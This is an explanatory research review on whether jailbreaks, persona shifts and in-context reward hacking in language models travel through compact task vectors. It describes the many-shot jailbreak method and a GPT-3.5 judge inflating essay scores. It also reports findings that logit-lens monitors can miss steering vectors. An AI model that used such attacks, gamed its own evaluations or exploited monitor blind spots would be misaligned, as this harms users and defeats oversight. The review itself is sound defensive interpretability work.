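# Are context-driven safety failures in language models carried by task vectors?

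## The question and what would answer it

Large language models write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train chat models further to answer helpfully, refuse dangerous requests and act as a polite assistant. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. The prompt also affects what the model does. A model given a dozen English words with their French translations will translate a thirteenth, even though the prompt contains no instruction to translate and the weights haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call each worked example a demonstration, or shot.

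In-context learning can work against safety training. A prompt can lead a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, take on a harmful character, or pursue a high score at the expense of the task. How this happens inside the model is only partly understood. Researchers studying simple tasks such as translation have found task vectors, which are internal states copied from a model while it processes demonstrations of a task. Inserting one while the model processes a prompt without demonstrations makes the model do the task. If task vectors also carry safety failures, developers might be able to detect or subtract the vectors. If the failures instead come from many small contributions, no small intervention would prevent them.

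### Three shifts

In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real harmful question at the end. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes it as a general weakness of large models with long prompts, seen in systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta. In the paper's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, attacks with four examples mostly failed, but the model was highly susceptible to attacks with 48.

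In persona adoption, a model takes on a different character. Chat models learn in training to answer as a helpful assistant, but a prompt can shift them into another character by telling them to play it or showing them how it talks. The shift can also happen gradually over a long conversation. Playing a pirate in a children's story is harmless, but the shift becomes a safety failure when the model takes on a character's readiness to deceive or injure people. Persona adoption overlaps somewhat with many-shot jailbreaking, because the invented exchanges in that attack also show an assistant with a different character. We can't tell from the output alone whether the model has picked up a rule ("answer harmful questions") or a character.

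In-context reward hacking happens when a model improves its score on some measure while the work being measured stagnates or gets worse. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge of college application essays. Over five rounds of editing, the judge's scores climbed well above those of human graders using the same rubric, and in the last round the human scores fell. A copy of the judge that saw each essay without the earlier rounds gave scores close to the human ones. GPT-4 showed a milder version of the effect. Both models are now old, but the experiment links the inflated scores to the shared history of the editing session.

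In all of these cases, the weights stay fixed and only the prompt changes. Removing the prompt also removes the shift. Whatever carries the shift must therefore be among the model's activations, the numbers it computes anew for each text. Researchers with access to the model can record and alter these activations.

### What researchers can record and alter

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token's position it keeps a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the step at the last position as

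$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of a small network that works on one position at a time, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the layer's $j$-th attention head. The running total $h$ is called the residual stream.

Attention heads are the components that copy information from earlier positions to the current one, so any effect that 48 invented exchanges have on the answer at the end of the prompt must pass through some of them. GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, has 448 heads (28 layers of 16), and the largest Llama 2 model has 5,120.

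Three techniques recur in work on this question. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property off the activations, for instance whether the prompt contains a jailbreak. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run, to see what changes in the output. Todd and colleagues, for example, ran a model on demonstrations with shuffled answers, which teach no task, and replaced one head's output with its average from intact demonstrations. If the right answer became more probable, the head had transported something about the task. (Summing the average outputs of the strongest heads gives what they call a function vector.)

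Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream, or removing one, to change behaviour. Researchers often build the steering vector as a difference in means, by averaging the activations over each of two contrasting sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other.

### Where the shift could sit

On the compact account, a few heads in one region of the model pick up the pattern in the prompt and write a single vector, which the rest of the model acts on. Something like this occurs for other behaviours. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender stereotypes in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by swapping "she" for "he" in sentences about people with stereotyped jobs. Altering ten of the small version's 144 heads had as much effect as altering all 144, and the first six of the ten came from two neighbouring layers.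 Ten were enough partly because many of the other heads worked against the effect.

On the diffuse account, many heads each contribute a little, at many positions and over many steps of the answer. The steps matter because every token the model writes becomes part of the text it reads next, so a small early shift can lead to a larger one. When Vig and colleagues studied single neurons, they found something closer to this for the gender-neutral pair "person" and "they". The effect was spread much more evenly across the layers than it was for gendered words, where it was mainly in the embeddings and the first hidden layer. So a finding about one behaviour is a poor guide to another, even within one family of models.

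An intermediate possibility is that hundreds of heads each write a small amount along the same direction. These amounts would add up because the residual stream is a sum. Switching off any one head, or any ten, would then have little effect, and a search for "the jailbreak heads" would find none. But a single vector, measured late enough in the model, would still capture most of the shift, and a developer could monitor or subtract it there.

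A weak version of this in-between account is true of any model behaviour. The model computes its next token from the last layer's vector, and for any two candidate tokens, such as the opening of a refusal and the opening of a compliant answer, some direction in that layer favours one over the other. Finding such a direction in the last layer therefore doesn't support the account. The account is substantive only if the direction appears well before the output and works for requests that weren't used to construct it.

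### Reading, producing and mediating

People who write that a behaviour "is" a direction in a model may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them differs.

A vector can be *read* by using a probe to recover from it whether the prompt contains a jailbreak. Vig and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. The information may be there by coincidence, and the model may not use it to choose its words. A prompt with 48 harmful exchanges differs from a bare question in length, topic and layout, so we should expect a probe to tell them apart.

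Adding a vector to a model's activations on an ordinary prompt can make the model comply with a harmful request. This is evidence that the vector can cause compliance, but not that the attacker's prompt works through the same vector. A model may have several internal mechanisms that lead to compliance, and the attacker's prompt may trigger a different one.

The context can instead act through the vector: the prompt changes the vector, and that change alters the answer. The vector is the carrier only if it mediates the shift in this way.

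The claim a developer needs depends on the use. A developer can build an alarm just by reading the vector, but if the alarm responds to an incidental feature, such as length, an attacker who discovers this can change that feature and keep the attack. Subtracting the vector is a targeted fix only if the context causes the failure through that vector.

### Share reproduced and share removed

Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, addresses the last of these claims. It measures how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Vig and colleagues applied it to language models. For context-driven failures, the treatment is the context, the outcome is the rate of bad behaviour, and the mediator is how far the residual stream activation extends in the direction of the vector in question.

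Write $Y(c, z)$ for the rate of harmful answers, where $c$ is 1 if the context is in the prompt and 0 if it is absent, and $z$ is 1 if the component has the value it takes with the context and 0 if it has the value it takes without. The total shift is $Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)$. Two fractions of it matter:

$$\text{share reproduced} = \frac{Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)}{Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)} \qquad \text{share removed} = \frac{Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)}{Y(1,1) - Y(0,0)}$$

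The share reproduced is how much of the shift appears when researchers supply the vector and leave out the context. The share removed is how much disappears when they keep the context and reset the component to its value without it. An example with invented numbers:

| Context in the prompt | Component along the vector | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| no | as without the context | 2% |
| no | as with the context | 32% |
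| yes | as with the context | 62% |
| yes | as without the context | 50% |

The context raises the rate of harmful answers by 60 percentage points. Adding the vector without the context raises the rate by 30 points, so the share of the effect reproduced is 0.5. Resetting the vector while the context is present lowers the rate by 12 points, so the share removed is 0.2.

Pearl (2011), in *The Mediation Formula*, interprets the two quantities as the extent to which mediation was sufficient for the response and the extent to which it was necessary. They would be equal in a purely additive system, but here they differ, which is a sign of redundancy. The other routes from the context to the answer raise the rate of harmful answers by 48 points on their own (from 2% to 50%), and the vector raises it by 30 on its own. Together they raise it by only 60 points, rather than 78. If each request either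 succeeds or fails under each condition, and adding a route never turns a success into a failure, then for at least 18 of every 100 requests the vector and the other routes are each enough on their own, so blocking only one wouldn't prevent the harmful answer. A paper that reported only the steering result could therefore truthfully attribute half of the jailbreak to a single vector, even though a developer who subtracted that vector would still have a model that answers harmfully half the time.

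The gap can also run the other way. In Pearl's invented drug trial, a treatment raises the cure rate by 46 points and also stimulates an enzyme. The enzyme without the drug would produce 3.5 of those points, less than a tenth. Giving the drug but holding the enzyme at its untreated level would remove 14 points, about 30%, so the enzyme mostly helps the drug work rather than curing patients by itself. A vector of that sort would have little effect in a steering experiment but would still be worth blocking. For preventing an outcome by acting on the mediating path, Pearl advises looking at the necessary part, which here means the share of the effect that blocking removes.

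Papers use the term "indirect effect" for two different quantities. Vig and colleagues compute it by setting the mediator to its changed value while keeping the original input, which corresponds to the share reproduced. In *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) use it for the drop that results from keeping the changed input but restoring the mediator to its original value, which corresponds to the share removed. They chose this definition because the indirect and direct effects then always add up to the total effect, even when the routes interact.

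Both shares also depend on the scale used. Ban and colleagues use log-odds instead of probabilities, and on that scale the invented example gives a share reproduced of 0.72 and a share removed of 0.11. The model's behavior is the same, but moving from 2% to 32% is a much larger step in log-odds than moving from 62% to 50%.

The share removed can also be low because the context is still in the prompt after the reset, so attention heads in later layers can read it again and write the same direction back. Resetting the component at only one layer may therefore understate what the vector carries. Resetting it at every later layer as well, and at each token of the answer, avoids this problem.

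### Pushing is a different experiment from resetting

Many published interventions do something else: they push. With $\hat v$ for the vector scaled to length one and $a_0$ for the component's value without the context, the two operations on an activation $h$ are

$$\text{reset: } h - (h \cdot \hat v - a_0)\,\hat v \qquad \text{push: } h - k\,\hat v$$

A reset removes the change that the context made along $\hat v$, so it has no effect if the context made no change there. A push subtracts a fixed amount $k$ along $\hat v$, and the experimenter usually chooses $k$ because it produces the desired effect.

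Suppose a context raises the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 62% without changing the model's activations along the refusal direction, a direction along which its tendency to refuse varies. Resetting the component along that direction to its value without the context leaves the rate at 62%, so the share of the increase removed is zero. Pushing the activations hard enough towards refusal might still lower the rate to 5%. That push may be a good defence, but the drop is no evidence that the jailbreak worked through the refusal direction, because the push could lower the rate whatever had raised it.

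Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, makes a similar distinction with a medical example. One can raise a substance in every patient's blood to a chosen concentration, or freeze it at the level each patient already has so that it can't respond to the treatment. Only freezing shows how much of the treatment's effect depends on the substance's response. Setting a model component to zero, a common shortcut, is like choosing a concentration, unless the component's value without the context is zero. Activation capping limits how far an activation can go along a direction and leaves it unchanged below the limit. The closer the limit is to the activation's ordinary value, the closer capping comes to resetting the activation to that value.

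The same caution applies when researchers add a vector to produce a behaviour. If they add three times the largest amount the context adds, the result shows what the vector can cause, but it does not count as a share reproduced in the sense above.

### Controls

A convincing test compares the vector with a random vector of equal size, added or removed at the same place. This comparison is needed because any large disturbance can stop a model from refusing, or reduce the number of harmful answers by turning the output into nonsense. Only the effect beyond that of random vectors can be attributed to the vector under study. For a reset, the fair comparison moves the activation the same distance in a random direction.

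The experiment also needs a harmless context of equal length. A difference in means between 48-shot jailbreaks and bare questions will also reflect the differences between long and short prompts and between dialogues and single requests. Using harmless exchanges in the same layout as the baseline removes most of those differences. Todd and colleagues' shuffled demonstrations serve the same purpose for simple tasks, since they keep the format but no longer teach the task. Pan and colleagues' essay results show why length should be considered separately. When author and judge saw the same single earlier round, the judge's scores drifted away from the human ones. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though there was more context.

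Finally, removing the vector must leave the model's other abilities intact, because a model that refuses everything or can no longer learn from its prompt is also immune to jailbreaks. Ackerman and Panickssery used further training instead of removing a vector, but their checks should apply to removal too. They gave the model 200 requests that it should refuse and 200 that only look dangerous, tested its conversation on a standard benchmark, and had it work out from up to 64 examples, with no instructions, that it should label each digit in a string as odd or even. The digit task matters most here because if removing a vector stops many-shot jailbreaking but also ruins performance on that task, the vector probably carries in-context learning in general.

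## Function vectors and task vectors in simple tasks

The best evidence for a compact carrier comes from simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word or the capital of a country. The answer is usually a single word, so researchers can score it automatically. Given an input without demonstrations or instructions, a model rarely produces the answer, so nearly all of its success with demonstrations comes from the context. In 2023, two groups independently found that for many such tasks, a single vector could replace the demonstrations.

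### From demonstrations to a vector

In a rough first test, Todd and colleagues averaged GPT-J's residual stream after layer 12 at the last token of many antonym prompts, then added that average while the model processed a new word without demonstrations. The model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a more effective vector, they looked for the attention heads that move information about the task to the last position.

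They first recorded each head's average output at that position on intact prompts for a task $t$, written $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ for head $j$ in layer $\ell$. On prompts with shuffled answers, in which "hot" might come with "slow", they then patched in these averages one head at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose:

$$\text{indirect effect} = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

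Here $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt and $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer $y$. If that probability is 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.16 after the replacement, the head's effect is 0.06. Averaging over prompts and tasks gives the head's average indirect effect. Todd and colleagues ranked the heads by this number, kept the top few as a set $A$, and summed their average outputs to make the function vector:

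$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Every task uses the same attention heads, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. In GPT-J, the ten strongest heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, and from the last token they attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations.

Todd and colleagues used more heads for larger models, such as 20 of 1,024 in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and 50 of 1,600 in the 13-billion version. In every model, they used about 2 or 3% of the heads. To test a vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model's layers. The table shows average accuracy over six tasks.

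| Model | Heads in the vector | Query alone | Query alone, plus vector | Shuffled demonstrations | Shuffled, plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 of 448 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 50 of 2,816 | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 of 5,120 | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so accuracy with intact demonstrations is 100% by construction. When the prompt contains only the query, the share reproduced is about 0.55 in GPT-J and 0.82 in Llama 2 70B. These shares are approximate because the vector is added at one layer, whereas the heads normally write at several. They are also averages, and results vary widely between tasks. In one set of GPT-J runs, the vector gave 83.2% accuracy on capitals but only 19.7% on past tenses.

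The vector works much better when the prompt includes shuffled demonstrations. These still show the layout and the kind of answer wanted, such as a city or a French word, which probably supplies part of what the vector lacks. If so, ordinary demonstrations affect the answer partly through routes other than the ten heads.

The vector also works in text that doesn't resemble a list of examples. After the words 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J produced the antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Even after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the model with the vector gave an antonym in 52.7% of cases. With the English-French vector, GPT-J completed 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours".

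### Overwriting the last position

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) copied a whole hidden state instead of summing the outputs of chosen heads. For example, the model should answer "Yellow" to the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". Hendel et al. replaced "Corn" with a dummy query, such as "Plum", ran the model up to some layer $L$, and copied the state at the final arrow as the task vector $\theta$. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no demonstrations and replaced the arrow's state at layer $L$ with $\theta$.

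The dummy query ensures that the vector can't contain the answer for "Corn", because the model hadn't seen the word when it computed the vector. Leaving out the demonstrations ensures that the later layers can't look at them. If the procedure works, the model's behaviour splits into two parts,

$$T([S, x]) \approx f(x;\, \theta(S))$$

where $T$ is the full model, $S$ the demonstrations and $x$ the query. The early layers compress the demonstrations into $\theta$, and the later layers apply it to the query.

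Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 tasks and seven models with between 2.8 and 30 billion weights, choosing the best layer for each model on separate data. The procedure kept around 80 to 90% of the model's accuracy with the demonstrations in the prompt. With neither demonstrations nor the copied state, the figure was 10 to 20%. Todd and colleagues got far worse results with averaged states, perhaps because they added the average to the existing state, while Hendel and colleagues replaced that state.

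In an ordinary run, however, the later layers can also attend to the demonstrations, so the output might depend more on them than on the vector. To test this, Hendel and colleagues kept demonstrations of one task in the prompt and overwrote the activation at the last position with the vector for a different task.

| Task in the demonstrations | Task of the injected vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no injection | Accuracy on the injected task |
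|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The models mostly performed the task encoded by the inserted vector. Later heads could still have restored the original task, but they largely did not. The experiment doesn't measure what share of the original task's effect was removed, because the new state came from a rival task rather than from a run without demonstrations, so it added a new instruction as well as erasing the old one. The overwriting also replaced everything else the position had gathered, including any information unrelated to the task.

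The vectors seem to represent the task rather than the particular examples. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task, using different demonstrations and dummy queries, and vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. They used 18 tasks, all with single-token answers, and caution that more complex cases may need more than one vector.

The task vectors discussed here are activations, but Ilharco and colleagues had coined the term earlier in 2023 for a direction in the space of a model's *weights*. A developer can add that direction to the weights to change what the model does in every conversation.

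### Removing the heads

Adding a vector shows what it can cause, but not whether the model needs the heads that write it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tests this by switching those heads off in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. It compares function-vector heads with induction heads, a simpler kind that earlier researchers had credited with in-context learning. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes that token more likely to come next. For example, if a text has mentioned "Ms Okafor" and the model reaches "Ms" again, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely.

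Yin and Steinhardt gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score. For the induction score, they fed the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice and measured how much each head, during the repeat, attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. For the function-vector score, they used Todd and colleagues' patching procedure. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap at all in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest. But the scores were related. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

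Yin and Steinhardt then removed between 1 and 20% of the heads, replacing each head's output with its average across all tasks, and tested the models with ten demonstrations on each of 19 tasks that they had not used to pick the heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and the gap widened with model size. Removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random ones, but this depended on the overlap between the two kinds. When they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights was about as harmful as removing heads at random. When they instead spared the top induction heads, removing function-vector heads still impaired the models substantially. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which has 70 million weights.

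This is the strongest sign that simple tasks depend on a small part of the model. Two per cent of the heads is about 20 in a model with 1,024. But the experiment removed each head's whole task-specific output, which may include more than the function vector, so it is more direct evidence that the tasks depend on a small set of heads than that they depend on a single direction. Adding the function vector to shuffled prompts restored most of the lost accuracy in most of the 12 models, but not in the 2.8-billion-weight version of Pythia.

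The result depends on how in-context learning is measured. Earlier studies often measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank with model size. The heads that let a model follow ten examples are therefore not the same as those that let it use a long text. A many-shot jailbreak contains many examples and is also long, so it is unclear in advance which heads it uses.

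### One vector, many sources

A function vector is a sum over heads, and each head's output draws on several demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, asked how the demonstrations combine. They took the function vector of a single prompt, where Todd and colleagues had averaged over many. To isolate one example's part in it, they blocked attention so that the last position could see only that example and the query, and recorded the vector $v_i$ that the heads produced. They then fitted the full prompt's vector as a weighted sum:

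$$v \approx w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n$$

The fitted vector was close to the real one, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction), and it accounted for at least 87.5% of the variance. These main results come from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with 20 function-vector heads and prompts of three, five or ten examples. A preliminary check with 20 examples on two tasks gave similar results. The close fit wasn't guaranteed by attention being a weighted average, because attention weights change with the rest of the prompt, while Wang and colleagues used one weight for each position across a whole batch of prompts.

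Suppose the task is to put verbs into the past tense and two directions matter, one for "past tense" and one for "copy the word unchanged". The pairs "let: let" and "set: set" fit both rules, but "make: made" fits only the past-tense rule.

| Example | Weight | Vector from the example alone (past, copy) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| let: let | 0.2 | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| set: set | 0.2 | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0.2) |
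| make: made | 0.6 | (2, 0) | (1.2, 0) |
| Sum | | | (1.6, 0.4) |

The sum favours the past tense by four to one. With equal weights, it would be (1.33, 0.67), or two to one. The clear example helps both because its vector points the right way and because it has more weight.

The fitted weights belong to positions, not to kinds of example, so the evidence that clear examples count for more comes from the heads' attention. In ten-example prompts for the past tense, three of the examples were clear. When Wang and colleagues blocked attention between examples, the clear ones drew 32% of the attention that the heads gave to examples, close to their 30% share of the prompt's examples. With normal attention the figure was 61%. The model evidently compares the examples before the heads combine them, so an example's weight depends on the other examples in the prompt. In further tests that separated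 where the heads attend from what they copy, better-aimed attention accounted for most of the consistent improvement in the vector.

Twenty heads reading ten examples make 200 contributions to one vector, each on average half a per cent of the total. Removing single heads or examples would therefore usually make the effect look diffuse, even though the total at the last position is a compact vector. But these are harmless word tasks with one-token answers, and whether harmful examples accumulate in the same way would need to be tested separately.

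Wang and colleagues also added the fitted sums to prompts without demonstrations, and recovered most of the accuracy that the real vectors gave. They report the best accuracy over a range of layers and strengths, with strengths up to 25 times the vector's natural size for Gemma 2 2B. This is good evidence that the sum can still make the model do the task, but accuracy at such strengths doesn't measure how much of the vector the sum reproduces.

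### Steering without a readable answer

If a vector carries a task, it might be possible to read the task from the vector. The usual tool is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state and lists the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. A monitor could use it to look for harmful words before the model writes them.

Decoding a function vector into words doesn't reliably show what the vector does. When Todd and colleagues tried it, the vector for plurals gave plural nouns, but the English-French vector gave nonsense. They also built a new vector that matched the antonym vector's top 100 decoded words. It produced antonyms 4.8% of the time, against 48.2% for the original, so the decoded words don't account for most of the antonym vector's effect.

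Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a preprint by an independent researcher, tested transfer between phrasings on a larger scale, with 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each task had eight phrasings, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "What is the antonym of {X}?". Testing the vector from each phrasing on the other seven gives 56 directed pairs per task and model, or 4,032 in all. Each vector was the difference in mean activations between prompts with five demonstrations and bare prompts, not a sum of head outputs, and the bare prompts already named the task. Most vectors transferred well. On the base Llama model, the antonym vector was 73.8% accurate on its own phrasing and 74.4% on the others, although the English-Spanish vector fell from 83.3% to 65.6%.

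Nadaf expected some tasks where the lens showed the right answer but steering failed. This happened in three of the 72 combinations of task and model. In ten others, steering worked even though, at every layer, the lens ranked the right answer among its top ten words in at most a tenth of cases. On the capitals task with the base Llama model, steering reached 88.0% and the lens reached 5.6%.

The gap looks larger than it is. The 88.0% is for the best phrasing, and the average over all eight is 66.5%. More importantly, the lens readings come from runs without the vector, so they show that the lens couldn't read the answer before steering, which is unsurprising if the model wasn't about to give it. The readings relevant to monitoring were taken after steering, and they differed between model families. In Mistral's instruction-trained model, adding the vector for object colours raised the lens's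 score from 1.2% to 91.8%. For capitals on the base Llama model, the score never rose above 7.8%.

Even that last figure needs care, because Nadaf counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens had to find it in the first. At the model's last layer, the lens shows the next-token prediction. If the capital is missing there but still appears in the output, the model most likely wrote another word or two first. A lens applied at each new token might have detected it.

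With these reservations, the study gives reason not to rely on the logit lens as a monitor. A vector added at an early layer can change the model's behavior even when the lens shows nothing suspicious at that position. Inspecting the vector itself is no more reliable, since vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy decoded mostly to fragments such as "deo" and "aday".

A trained probe may recover answers that the lens misses. Nadaf trained small neural networks to predict the answer from the unsteered states and tested them on inputs they hadn't seen. The probes recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. In the best case, predicting a word's first letter on Gemma's instruction-trained model, the right letter was in the probe's top ten 91.2% of the time, against 8.1% for the lens. To check that the probes weren't using shortcuts, Nadaf trained matching ones on scrambled labels.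 For object colours, the scrambled-label probes did at least as well as the real ones on all six models, since a probe that always guesses common colours will usually have the right one in its top ten. The colour results are therefore not evidence that the probes found the answer in the states.

In the other five cases the probes failed too, but a stronger probe might succeed. A safety monitor would only need to detect whether the model's activations had shifted towards some unwanted behaviour, not identify the answer. A probe trained on examples of that shift could look for it directly, but Nadaf's probes were given only unsteered runs, so their results don't show how well this would work.

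### Vectors that no prompt wrote

So far every vector has come from prompts with demonstrations. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, made theirs without any. They left the model's weights alone, added a vector $\theta$ to the residual stream, and adjusted its numbers by gradient descent (repeated small corrections that reduce an error) to minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

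where $x$ is a query with no demonstrations and $y$ is the correct answer. The training never compares $\theta$ with anything the model computes from a list of examples. It rewards whatever makes the right answer more probable.

The trained vectors worked better than the extracted ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over seven datasets, they beat vectors extracted by Hendel and colleagues' method and by Todd and colleagues' method at every layer. In early layers they matched or exceeded the model's accuracy with eight demonstrations, which was just under 80%. They also worked where extracted vectors do badly, such as in late layers, and when Yang and colleagues added them at the fourth token instead of the last. On a standard test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, a single trained vector reached 92.89%, slightly better than a common lightweight fine-tuning method that adjusted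 twice as many parameters.

Yang and colleagues showed that a model's late layers can use a task vector, given the right one. The extracted vectors in the earlier experiments lost their effect when added late in the model, but that failure was due to the vectors and is weak evidence of what the model can respond to.

It also shows that a vector can make a model perform a task without being the vector the model computes from the prompt. A trained vector that does better than the demonstrations must differ from the vector they produce, or at least from the versions researchers have extracted. Both kinds lead to correct antonyms, so we can't use the antonyms to determine which one the model uses when it reads examples. There is better evidence for the extracted vectors, because they come from the prompt and because removing the heads that write them damages the model's ability to learn from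 examples. For a vector trained to make a model answer harmful questions, we would have no such evidence unless a reset during a real jailbreak showed that the attack depends on it.

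## Where one vector fails to carry a simple task

Single vectors work well for tasks with one-word answers, such as capitals and antonyms, if researchers take the vector from the last token of the prompt and insert it at the same position. They work much worse at other positions, on answers with several parts, on tasks that run in two directions, and when the form of the prompt changes. These tasks are all harmless, but each failure affects how a developer should decide what to subtract, and where, to remove a harmful shift.

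### Replacing one position, then all of them

In a small preprint, *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) looked for the place in a prompt where a model represents the task. They worked mainly with Meta's 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B and used eight tasks, such as capitalizing a word, repeating it, counting its letters or doubling a number. Each prompt had five demonstrations followed by a query. They ran the model on ten prompts for one task, averaged the activation at one position, and wrote that average into the same position of a prompt for a different task. For example, if the average comes from the capitals task and the new prompt teaches repetition, the task has transferred when the model answers the query "cat" with "CAT" instead of "cat cat".

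Replacing the activation at the last token of the last demonstration did not produce a transfer at any of the 28 layers, and neither did replacing the activation at the first token of the query. The model hardly seemed to rely on the demonstration token, since accuracy stayed at 100% when Cheng and Zhang overwrote its activation at layer 14 with zeros or random numbers.

They then replaced many positions at once. When they replaced every demonstration token at layer 8, about 30% of the way through the model, the capitals task displaced the repetition task in 96% of 50 trials. Replacing only the answers gave 94%, and replacing only the questions gave 0%. Nearly all the answer tokens had to be replaced for the task to transfer well. Over three pairs of tasks that transferred well, replacing seven of the roughly 19 answer tokens gave 1% transfer, ten gave 10%, and all of them gave 90%.

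Cheng and Zhang conclude that each answer token contributes something necessary. That is hard to square with their own finding that destroying one of them does no harm. A contest between the two tasks would explain both results. Any demonstrations left untouched still point to the old task, and later layers can read them, so a few foreign activations change nothing. (It can't be a simple majority vote, since replacing ten of 19 rarely sufficed.)

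The 96% is also for one of the best pairs. Only seven of the 56 ordered pairs reached 50%. The paper reports a mean of 16.7%, although its full matrix averages about 12.3%. Some of the failures look inevitable. All seven pairs that transferred the doubling task scored 0%, but the queries in those prompts were words or letters, which have no double. In the other direction, transferring the capitals task into doubling prompts scored 100%, presumably because the capital form of "5" is "5" and the model only had to copy it. The low mean therefore reflects the choice of tasks as well as the model.

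These results are compatible with the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues, which come from the last token of the prompt, because Cheng and Zhang never replaced that token. The single positions they tried all come earlier: the end of the last demonstration, a separator and the start of the query. Adding noise to the first query token in the first half of the layers removed 53 to 100% of the model's accuracy, and they conclude that the query position is necessary for the task. But that token contains some or all of the word the model must transform, so noise there would ruin performance on any task.

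If anything, the pattern across layers favours a compact vector late in the process. Replacing the demonstrations worked 96% of the time at layer 8, 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16. We would expect this if the last position collects the task from the demonstrations in the middle layers, since changing the demonstrations would then have little effect in later layers. Cheng and Zhang describe a similar flow of information towards the query, but didn't test where it ends up. They suggest that earlier researchers succeeded with a single vector because they averaged over many prompts, which combined the scattered information. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, since Hendel and colleagues' method copies the state from a single prompt.

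For a harmful context, the number of positions a correction has to cover would then depend on the layer where it is applied. A jailbreak with dozens of invented answers may contain thousands of answer tokens, and a correction in the early layers might have to cover nearly all of them. Subtracting the same vector at every position might not be enough, because transfer for Cheng and Zhang's best-tested pair fell from 95% to 55% when they inserted the right activations in a shuffled order. After the last position has collected the pattern, a correction at that position might be enough. Cheng and Zhang tested only models with 1 to 3 billion weights, and many of their experiments had 10 or 20 trials per condition, so the 30% depth in particular may not hold for larger models.

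### What a probe can read

Cheng and Zhang used a very simple probe that averaged the activations for each task and assigned a new activation to the task with the nearest average. From layer 4 onwards, it identified the task from the last demonstration token 100% of the time, even though replacing the activation at that position had no effect. This suggests more generally that a probe's accuracy is not enough to show that replacing an activation will have an effect.

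Part of the reason is that a probe can tell tasks apart from the answers alone. The last token of a demonstration is the end of an answer, and "CAT", "positive" and "10" are easy to distinguish whether or not the model has inferred the task. The probe was already right 75% of the time at the first layer. The rest of the reason is that even if the token holds information about the task, four other demonstrations hold it too, so altering one copy has no effect on the answer.

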